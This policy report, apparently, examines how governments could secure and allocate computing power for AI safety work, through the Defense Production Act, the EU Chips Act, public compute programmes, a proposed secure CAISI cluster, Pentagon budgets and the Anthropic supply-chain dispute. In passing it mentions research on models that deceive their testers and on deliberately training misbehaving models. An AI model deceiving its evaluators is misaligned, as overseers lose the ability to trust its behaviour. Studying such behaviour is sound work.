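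A lapse in the Defense Production Act would hurt a civilian office more than the armed forces. The power to give new orders priority ratings would expire, unlike permanent provisions such as those on protection from liability, voluntary agreements between companies and the review of foreign investment. In earlier lapses the military could use other laws, such as a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 that covers goods for the armed forces. A testing institute in the Commerce Department has no such fallback, so it would have to place its orders while the law was in force and rely on suppliers to keep to the schedule.

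The stopgap also bars agencies from using its money for projects that had no funding in fiscal year 2026. Even if Homeland Security approved a safety programme in early December, the programme would still need money not subject to this restriction.

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the powers to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

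The bill would make ratings harder to use by letting the President use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A safety programme would have to address such an emergency as well as fall within the definition. Presidents can declare national emergencies quite freely, as Trump did for energy on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the condition might be more of a political obstacle than a legal one. It would still suit sudden threats better than research that continues for years.

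Other parts of the bill would help a civilian office. The Secretary of the Treasury would replace the Secretary of Defense as manager of the Fund. The director of the White House budget office would become executive director of the Defense Production Act Committee and would coordinate the priority system. A member of the committee, instead of the President, would decide on section 303 purchases. The bill would no longer require an Act of Congress above $50 million, but it would also end the President's waivers. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for the largest owners of chips.

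### Europe's crisis powers

The European Union has a narrower power to prioritise chip orders. Under the European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, the European Commission can issue priority-rated orders only during a declared crisis. National governments declare the crisis through the Council of the EU, on a proposal from the Commission, for up to 12 months at a time. The chip shortage must be serious enough to stop the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors such as energy, health, digital infrastructure and defence.

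Even then, the Commission can use these orders only as a last resort, and only on companies that accepted the duty in return for a special status under the Act or as a condition of public funding. The price has to be fair and reasonable. A company can ask to be excused if it lacks the capacity or if the order would be an unreasonable economic burden.

The penalties are much heavier than the American ones, which are capped at $10,000. A large company can owe up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover for each working day it disobeys, which is up to about €400,000 a day for a company with €10 billion of annual sales.

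However, the European power would currently do little for safety work. Its definition of a crisis concerns essential products, not research, although a public body that tested AI for use in hospitals or power grids might have a claim. Europe also makes hardly any advanced accelerators. The plant that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make older types of chip for cars and industrial machines. The Commission can give a European hospital priority for a controller chip, but neither it nor Washington can compel Taiwan to supply accelerators.

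The EU has also been reluctant to use the system. It did not declare a crisis in autumn 2025, when a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia threatened car production in several countries. The Commission has been revising the Act since 2025. The revision would help safety work if it included testing by public authorities in the definition of a crisis and extended the duty on chip factories to data centres that receive public money.

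### Conditions on land and subsidies

The United States could also attach duties to public money, as Europe does, without using the Defense Production Act. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the American subsidy law for chip factories, companies that wanted more than $150 million had to submit plans for their workers' childcare and accept limits on expansion in China. A future subsidy could require a company to offer a small part of its output or computing to safety work at the normal price.

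The government can add conditions most easily before it signs an award. Many of the large awards under the 2022 law are already contracts, and a company would expect something in return for changing them. Signed awards can still be renegotiated, as in August 2025, when the government converted Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10% in the company.

A government has similar influence over data centres built on its land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer federal sites for large AI data centres. Developers would have had to meet security standards, and the government would have evaluated the national security implications of models built there. President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 but kept the plan to use federal land. The Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge, which once supplied the country's isotopes.

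A lease that reserved even 1% of such a site's chips for safety work would give the office a lot of computing. One gigawatt could run about 780,000 H100s at the power draw of a typical H100 server, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. The office's share would be up to 7,800 chips, about 15 times as many as in the largest evaluation cluster in the Federation of American Scientists memo. They would already have power and fast connections, and the office would not need to determine that they were essential to the national defense.

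The developer would want compensation, probably through a lower rent. If the government asked for too much, developers would build on private land instead. The lease would also need to cover busy periods. A right to 1% of the hours is of little use if the owner can choose which hours, so the lease would have to guarantee blocks of time on connected chips, with penalties if the owner failed to provide them.

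## Public programmes that hand out computing time

A government that owns or rents computers can decide who uses them without compelling any company. Davies and Vipra (2025) call this public compute in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. Some governments run general-purpose supercomputers, and others build machines for AI or link up smaller centres. A few give researchers and start-ups vouchers to spend with commercial cloud companies.

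Safety researchers can already apply to most of these programmes, but they compete with far larger numbers of biologists, physicists and start-up founders. The machines are also small compared with those of the leading AI developers.

### How programmes choose their users

Most programmes publish an open call and ask outside experts to review the proposals. Reviewers can usually spot the best and worst but find it harder to rank those in between. To deal with this, assessors on one British route sort applications into three tiers and give the top tier priority. They may then choose at random from the middle tier until the accelerator-hours run out, according to Startup Mag.

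A programme can also reserve shares of a machine's time for particular users. Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge with more than 4,000 AMD accelerators, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a server with eight accelerators). Half of this time goes to the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's AI-for-science programme, and the other half to paying users, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. A government could likewise reserve 5% of a machine's time for safety work, so that safety groups would compete only with one another for it.

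Directors of the Energy Department's large computing centres also award some of the computing time, typically a tenth to a fifth, at their own discretion. These awards suit urgent work, such as testing a model before its release, because a director can decide in days. They also depend heavily on one person's judgement, as penicillin rationing did under Chester Keefer.

### From a three-page request to a running job

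The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The programme combines time on federal and university machines with services donated by companies. Suppose a university group wants to know whether a certain kind of training reward makes small models deceive their testers. It plans ten runs, each using a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, which would take about 74,000 hours on an H100.

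Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026) describe the application procedure in *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*, a presentation at the University of Utah. The group writes a proposal of no more than three pages and tries to send it by the 15th of the month. For the first call, in 2024, the NAIRR Pilot asked applicants for their goal, timetable, estimated hours and experience with similar machines. They also had to state whether the work could run in a commercial cloud.

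At least two reviewers read the proposal. If they support it, a committee with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources matches it to a machine, and may change the hours or the machine requested. If the group's chosen machine is too full, the NAIRR Pilot moves the project to another that meets its needs as closely as possible. The group should therefore state the smallest number of runs that would still answer its question.

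The group hears the result within three months, and setting up its accounts takes another one to three weeks. If it applied on 10 June, it could start its first job by about the beginning of October. That is quick for a research grant but too slow for testing a model before its release.

The matching committee could make some safety researchers uneasy, because the programme's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A group that studies how one company's models deceive people may not want that company to read its plans. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can hide their proposals from the other partners, but they give up the donated cloud time and model access.

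The 2024 rules also required every project to publish its results, and the NAIRR Pilot posts each project's title, abstract and lead researcher. The Atomic Energy Commission practised the same kind of openness with isotopes. This openness suits most alignment research, but not a study that finds a reliable way to get a model to help with a biological weapon.

### What the programmes have

The main programmes differ widely in size and purpose:

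| Programme | Accelerators | Who decides | Place of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | Equivalent to about 5,000 H100s in 2025 | Expert reviewers, then a committee of suppliers | Part of one of six research focus areas |
| Genesis Mission, United States | 4,000 in Lux; 10,000 more on the way in May 2026; 100,000 planned | Energy Department | None of the 12 large awards of October 2026 |
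| AI Research Resource, Britain | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel | Research funding agency and technology ministry | Priority access promised to UK AISI |
| AI Factories, European Union | About 24,000 in JUPITER, the largest machine | EuroHPC, a joint European body, and host centres | Main focus on industry, start-ups and applied research |
| CalCompute, California | None yet | A consortium that is still planning it | Safe AI among the stated aims |
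| IndiaAI Mission, India | About 38,000, in private data centres | Government, which approves users for subsidies | Open to researchers, students and start-ups |

None of these programmes appears to publish how many accelerator-hours go to safety work. Reading the project abstracts could give a rough estimate for NAIRR. Atkins and colleagues list eight projects with local participants, including one on detecting misalignment in language models and another on the accuracy, robustness and bias of compressed models. Eight projects from one state are too few to represent reliably the roughly 900 research teams and educators that NAIRR has served (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).

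Safety work was more prominent when NAIRR began. The first call put "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" ahead of every other subject, and AI safety was among the aims of the first 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists safety as one of five subject areas in the next call, alongside cancer treatment and farming, along with eight broader themes. By June 2026, the focus area closest to safety covered AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve "interpretability, security and trust". A theme in a call can evidently steer a programme, but officials can drop it at the next call.

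Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, estimated that NAIRR's computing came to about 5,000 H100s and judged this too little for the country's researchers. Individual awards can also be small. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas machine, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The retraining study above would need much more computing than that, even if each of those hours covered a server with several chips.

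NSF is now making the programme permanent. It has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will run a single portal and train users, but the award covers coordination and support rather than new chips. More computing should come from Horizon, a machine with 4,000 Nvidia accelerators at the University of Texas. It opened to early users in November 2026. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) quotes an NSF adviser who calls Horizon the agency's biggest investment in computing infrastructure so far.

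The Genesis Mission, which President Trump established in November 2025, has far more money. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that it received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in its first year. Partners contributed computing and technology worth $2.5 billion. The programme has since spread to 20 federal agencies, with combined commitments of more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*.

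The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up science. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists the large awards of October 2026, which fund work in fields including fusion, geothermal energy, rare earths, enzymes and particle physics. None of the 12 projects is about making AI systems safe. The three Genesis projects that AMD has named as users of Lux work on fusion plants, materials and water forecasting, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. A safety group could apply under a broader heading, but it would have to present its work as a contribution to science or energy.

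Britain's AI Research Resource consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Its easiest route, Gateway, offers up to 10,000 accelerator-hours over three months but no money, according to Startup Networks. On H100-class chips, that is enough for one training run at a thousandth of GPT-4's scale, but not for the two runs needed to make a comparison. A company backed by the government's Sovereign AI Unit can receive up to a million hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

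The British government promised UK AISI priority access to computing time when it set up the institute in 2023. The number of hours the institute has used does not seem to be public. University researchers have had less encouragement to do safety work. The priority areas in a 2025 call were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. Another call that November, *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), was on AI for science.

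The EU lets researchers use its shared supercomputers free, and companies can use them if they publish their results. Its AI Factories add support for start-ups and industry. When Nagar and Eaves wrote, Europe planned 15 of these centres by 2026 and nine new supercomputers, which would triple the network's AI capacity. They doubt the expansion will close Europe's gap with the United States.

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, is at a much earlier stage. SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, only created a group to plan the cluster, and building it will require more state funding.

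In India's programme, the machines mostly belong to private companies. Cloud companies offer accelerators through a government marketplace, and the government pays up to 40% of the price for users it approves. The government can therefore add capacity without building any itself. Davies and Vipra warn that such vouchers may simply subsidise companies that already dominate the market. For a safety programme, there would also be a conflict of interest, because some of those companies build the models the programme would examine.

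### How far public machines can go

A common objection to public compute is that it is too small for experiments on the latest models. Lux peaks at 20 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s by Epoch AI's measure. That is less than 1% of the fleet Anthropic was using in December 2025, and about a quarter of what Anthropic may have devoted to safety work. JUPITER's 24,000 accelerators come to about 2% of the same fleet. Britain plans to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but 20 times Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips would be about 109,000, or 9% of Anthropic's December 2025 fleet.

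A comparison with whole fleets makes the public machines look less useful than they are, because no safety study needs a whole fleet. The Genesis half of Lux provides

1.75 million node-hours × 8 × 2.5 ≈ 35 million H100-hours a year,

where 2.5 is the number of H100s that match one of its chips. Retraining a model of GPT-4's scale takes about 7.4 million, so that half could complete nearly five such runs a year. A model of Grok 3's scale would occupy it for four years. A 5% share of the whole machine would come to 3.5 million H100-hours, enough for more than 470 runs at a thousandth of GPT-4's scale.

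Public machines can support many small and medium-sized experiments, but an office can't use them to test whether a result holds for the newest models. It would have to do that inside a company or on a much larger public machine.

Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced two systems with Nvidia and Oracle: Equinox, with 10,000 accelerators, and Solstice, with 100,000. In May 2026 Equinox was still being installed, according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*. The same source gives Solstice's speed as 5,000 exaflops, or 5 × 10²¹ operations a second. If this refers to 4-bit arithmetic, as seems likely, Solstice would be equivalent to around a million H100s. That is close to Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, although AI companies' fleets will have grown by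 the time Solstice opens, if it is built.

If safety researchers could use Solstice, the objection about size would largely no longer apply. But Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, found it unclear who was paying for the machine, where it would be located and what kind of research it was for. A government that wanted a share of the machine for safety work could secure one more easily now, before other users have made their plans.

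### Whether to own or rent

Public machines also become outdated quickly. Horizon opened with Nvidia's Blackwell chips after years of planning and building, and by then the design for Solstice had already switched from Blackwell to the next generation of chips. An office that buys a cluster must choose its chips long before it knows what its researchers will need.

The alternative to buying chips is renting them. A cluster of 512 accelerators at $40,000 each would cost about $4.1 million a year if the chips lasted five years, before electricity and staff. At a hypothetical rent of $4 an hour, the same sum would pay for about a million chip-hours, or 23% of what the cluster could deliver running nonstop. At these prices, renting is cheaper for an institute that tests a few models a year, while a research programme that keeps its chips busy day and night is better off owning them.

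Renting also lets a programme move to newer hardware, and the British government seems to want some of this flexibility. In July 2026 it added a cloud access call to the documents for its *AI Research Resource* (2026). But a renter depends on the market. With memory makers sold out into 2027 and large buyers holding long contracts, a small institute might find no capacity when it needs it. Paying in advance for an option to rent would protect it better than a budget alone.

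Lux offers something between the two. Its paying users must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six months, enough to run about 320 accelerators continuously or 3,200 for 18 days. They can use the hours in jobs of almost any size. CAISI could get the computing for a national evaluation cluster this way without constructing a building. Lux's security controls cover export-controlled data, but an institute would need much stronger ones to hold the weights of a frontier model.

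Some funders combine rented computing with grants. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, has offered researchers money as well as cloud credits from Amazon. The money can pay for staff, which addresses a problem with schemes such as Gateway, where a group can win 10,000 hours but have nobody to use them. But donated credits usually work with only one supplier, and the donor can stop providing them. A government that pays for the credits itself could at least promise them for the length of a project.

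Researchers who receive computing time also need a model to study. The Genesis platform partly meets this need by offering access to frontier models alongside computing, so teams do not have to negotiate a separate purchase. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes how users pick a model and receive a key. NAIRR could offer something similar, because several developers are already partners.

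Such access is enough for testing how a released model behaves, but not for interpretability research or testing before release. A programme could ask developers for weights or unreleased models in return for something they value, such as public research time or independent testing, but developers could refuse. Until developers agree to share them, public compute will mostly help researchers who work with open-weight models or train their own small models.

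### A secure cluster for CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an enlarged CAISI, called CAISI+, with two supplies of computing. A small, highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, would hold models that could be dangerous if stolen. Less sensitive tests would run on the Energy Department's machines under a formal agreement. The Commerce Department would keep control of the testing, so the institute would not have to compete with fusion and cancer research for time on its own chips.

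The memo estimates that setting it up would cost $155–275 million, on top of running costs. The roughly $20 million for 512 accelerators would be 7–13% of the setup cost, so giving CAISI priority for chips would solve only a small part of the problem. The annual budget, at most $155 million, would still be below the $200–300 million that the memo gives for running Oak Ridge's supercomputing centre.

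In the first six months, CAISI would borrow classified facilities from the Energy Department and start designing and procuring its own. Construction would begin after about a year. The facility needs this much time because its security standard, the highest in a scheme from the research organisation RAND, is meant to stop an attack by a hostile state. According to the memo, meeting that standard will take new research as well as construction, so the cost estimate could easily be too low.

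Size is the least important objection here, and access to models is a more serious one. CAISI+ would build on CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers, so the secure facility could not examine a company's model if the company declined to hand over the weights. The memo recommends that the White House study whether the government needs legal powers to get models for testing. It would be sensible to settle that question before building the facility.

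Secrecy would also make CAISI+ harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' proposals for its first six months include exempting sensitive commercial material from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would probably insist on this, but the office could still publish which kinds of tests it ran and how many hours each took.

### Government data centres for the riskiest research

The economist Samuel Hammond proposed a much larger programme in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would build data centres without connections to outside networks, perhaps under the Energy Department, and sort AI research into tiers by risk. Companies could continue low-risk work as before, but for medium-risk work they would have to disclose their plans and accept testing. They could carry out the largest and most dangerous training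 runs only in the government's data centres.

The top tier would need legal compulsion, but the government could build the data centres without it. Some would serve outside researchers studying how large models work internally. In others, researchers would deliberately train models to misbehave and build models more powerful than companies could yet justify commercially. Hammond argues that this is the only way to learn what such models can do years before they reach the market. He accepts that it might produce a dangerous system, but thinks it would be better to discover this under controlled conditions.

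He expected "several billion dollars" to be enough to train models beyond anything companies would pay for. This was plausible in 2023, since he put the upper estimate for GPT-4's training at $200 million. By 2026, Anthropic alone was spending several billion dollars on computing every quarter. A government could still outspend one company, but with only several billion dollars it would be following the companies rather than seeing the dangers before they did.

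The plan to open large models to outside researchers has held up much better. The government could run the best open-weight models in its own data centres, let interpretability researchers record the models' internal states, and pay for experiments with no commercial value. It could do this without leading the world in training, and a few thousand accelerators would support much of the work.

### A compute fund for the EU AI Office

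The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. With a discretionary compute fund, it could buy cloud time or pay outside testers without waiting for a place on a European supercomputer. Officials would spend from the fund when concerns arose about a model and report the spending afterwards.

The cost would depend mainly on how many models the Office wanted to test. At a hypothetical €4 per chip-hour, a two-week test on 256 accelerators would cost about €344,000, so €10 million a year would pay for 29 such tests. The same budget would pay for only a third of one retraining run at GPT-4's scale, so the fund would be good value for testing but poorly suited to supporting large alignment experiments.

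The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, an advantage few public computing programmes share. The Office's testers would therefore depend less on a developer's goodwill. If the Office asked for a model's weights, it would still need somewhere secure to run the model. To test models through a developer's own interface, it could start with a modest fund and a few good engineers.

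## Offices with one customer and offices with many

The public computing programmes take applications from thousands of researchers. The US government's largest new computing plans serve only the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and are hundreds of times larger than anything proposed for CAISI. An office that buys for one customer can act quickly because it doesn't have to weigh anyone else's needs, but for the same reason it is a poor judge of how many chips should go to safety work.

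### The two kinds of office

A single-customer office secures supply for one body, and the head of that body can settle any dispute among the people who use the supply. An allocating office divides a supply among two or more claimants by a stated rule, and no claimant can order another to give way.

An office with many users still has one customer if a single official is in charge of them all. The Army and the Navy may both want time on a Pentagon cluster, but the Secretary of Defense is in charge of both and can choose between them. The Secretary has no authority over a university or over CAISI, so an office that served all of them would need a rule for choosing.

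| | Single-customer office | Allocating office |
|---|---|---|
| Whose needs count | The customer's | Those of every recognised claimant, weighed by a rule |
| What information it sees | The customer's plans and technical needs, in detail | All the requests and the total supply, in less detail and with some exaggeration |
| Who can complain | The customer's own staff, through their superiors; suppliers, in court | Any claimant, to the head of the office or an appeal body |
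| How secret it is | As secret as the customer's work | The rule and the shares can be public, even if some requests are not |
| What it does when demand exceeds supply | Seeks more money, a higher priority or someone else's share | Cuts, delays or refuses some requests |

The last row has the largest effect on everyone else. A single-customer office has done its job once its customer has what it wants, and it needs to know the total supply only if suppliers start refusing its orders. An allocating office has to estimate the total supply before it makes any promises.

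Real offices often do not fully match these descriptions. An allocating office can favour its most powerful claimant, and a single-customer office can lend spare capacity to outsiders. What an office does in a shortage is therefore worth examining along with its charter.

### The Pentagon and the spy agencies as customers

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office dates from 2021 and supports the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders follow a battle and combine intelligence. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its aim was "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Safety research could serve that aim by making military systems more reliable, but the office would find it hard to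 justify a study of deception in civilian chatbots.

The renamed office has also become more secretive. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website names only two officials and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. A source also told Vincent that several senior posts were unfilled. Military users can presumably find out whom to call, but a company or a member of Congress may struggle to.

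The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the AI Arsenal initiative, its plan for its own computers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would pay for hardened data centres at several sites, cleared for top-secret work, and for their first accelerators. The Pentagon now funds scattered clusters and wants to manage them as one portfolio. At the earlier hypothetical price of $40,000 each, $29.5 billion would buy about 740,000 accelerators, though a good part of the money would go on buildings and power.

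A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government, not just the military. If that happened, the Pentagon would become an allocating office, because it would have to decide how much computing time to give departments it does not command. The budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop do not mention a rule for sharing. One per cent of the request would buy about 7,400 chips for civilian testing, about 14 times the 512 in the largest cluster proposed for CAISI.

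The intelligence agencies have a separate plan. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to get them newer chips (reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks, because those versions required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

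The agencies' buildings limited them more than Nvidia's output did. Grace Blackwell chips need a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling, and the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable data centres. Their classified models run mostly on a part of Amazon's cloud that is physically separate from the commercial part, and Amazon cannot quickly convert ordinary data centres for secret work. Even with the money, the agencies would have faced a long wait, and a priority rating on the chips would have helped them little.

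### What Congress has funded

By early December 2026, Congress had not funded the AI Arsenal request. The Pentagon had asked for the money outside the regular budget, in a $350 billion package that Congress could pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the package includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That sum presumably covers the $29.5 billion request. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* notes that one part of the plan, a $4.2 billion line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, has no regular funding.

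The package has little chance of passing in full. The House adopted a budget resolution that allows $60 billion for defence, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate had not acted by mid-October, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that month to keep pressing for at least $350 billion whatever happened in the midterm elections. But Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size is "not going to happen", quoted in Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

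Senate appropriators offered a partial alternative in November. Their bill would move nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defence budget. *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, lists the main items: $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. These total $55.7 billion, which leaves about $13 billion for everything else the bill would move. AI Arsenal alone would cost more than twice that.

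The senators also objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. Stopgap laws do not extend such money, and the current stopgap law could not pay for the Sovereign AI line, which had no funding in 2026.

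The intelligence agencies have done slightly better. The administration was moving $800 million from other programmes to get them computing power sooner, enough for at most 20,000 chips at the earlier price. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion when the plan became public, and there seems to be no public record that it has, although much of the intelligence budget is secret.

A single customer's budget can also be less unified than it looks. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that commands buy most of their AI software from the accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which the war with Iran had drained. The White House's emergency funding request in June included no dedicated money for the AI software that the President had just told the forces to adopt. Lackey's company sells such software, so he has a financial interest, but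 his point about the accounts is sound. Safety research paid for from the same accounts would probably be even harder to fund in wartime than software for commanders.

### Whether the Super Intelligence Force can allocate anything

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

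The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members agreed to commission the President's science advisers to study AI risks, and that Michael will build a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. According to Hindustan Times, the charter calls for recommendations to the President on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

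None of this lets the Force allocate chips. It has no known budget for buying them and owns no computers. The President's standing order gives the powers of the Defense Production Act to departments, not to task forces. MeriTalk reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton's new role would have.

The Force could still influence an allocation. Its members include Hegseth, who can approve the highest priority rating, and it could advise the President to approve a programme for safety work or to reserve part of a federal machine. But Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Michael is a senior Pentagon official, so two of its four leaders come from the government bodies that most want accelerators for themselves. CAISI would need someone other than these two to argue for its share.

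### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in 2026 showed how the Pentagon uses its powers over supply as a single powerful customer. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading developer to put models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude since March 2025 under terms that limited some uses. In September 2025 it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

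The Pentagon then threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, or to label the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as essential to national defense and the second treats it as a danger. They make more sense as bargaining, since both press Anthropic to change its terms.

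The Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, and Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to rule on it.

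Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Anthropic won under the first law. Judge Rita Lin in California had blocked the wider ban in March, and on 27 August she struck down the designation. She found that a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract is not an adversary engaged in sabotage. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

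Anthropic lost under the second. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". He also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views.

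Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or could be designated supply chain risks, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The two laws are worded differently, so the rulings are easier to reconcile on what the laws mean than on whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies can use it.

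The Pentagon makes a serious argument that officers who rely on a system in combat need to know it will work, and that a supplier that can train in its own limits has some control over what those officers can do. Any customer may refuse a product on those grounds. But the Pentagon also stopped its contractors from using the product in their defence work, and it did so to remove restrictions that Anthropic regarded as safety measures. A single-customer office with power over chips could put similar pressure on any developer whose safety policy conflicted with the office's aims.

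The NSA still wanted Anthropic's product. In May, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the agency keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the designation, partly because the model could run on the older chips the agency already had. Officials were completing a contract restricting the model's use on Americans' data, and the White House wanted it to serve as a template for other companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The spy agencies could easily accept the limit because the law already restricts what they collect on Americans. If the Pentagon had bought AI for the whole government, Anthropic would have had no other government customer, and the NSA would have lost a model it wanted.

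### The feasibility dispute of 1942

The American war economy is a better test of what an allocating office can do against a powerful customer. In 1942, economists at the War Production Board calculated that the armed forces had ordered more than the country could make. Jim Lacey's *Keep from All Thoughtful Men* (2011) is a history of these economists and their influence on strategy.

Robert Nathan chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and Stacy May ran its statistical work. Their colleague Simon Kuznets had helped create the official estimates of American national income in the 1930s. Kuznets projected what the economy could produce, subtracted what civilians needed to live and work, and compared the remainder with the military programme. He then checked the result against the supply of raw materials, factories and workers.

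The 1943 programme called for $92.9 billion of munitions and war construction, about 24% more than the roughly $75 billion the Board thought feasible. Each service had asked for what its own plans required, and no service was responsible for totalling the orders.

In September, Nathan sent Kuznets's findings to Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation. Somervell replied that he was unimpressed and that the reports should be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". Nathan answered that the problem was so grave that he hesitated to take the general's memorandum seriously.

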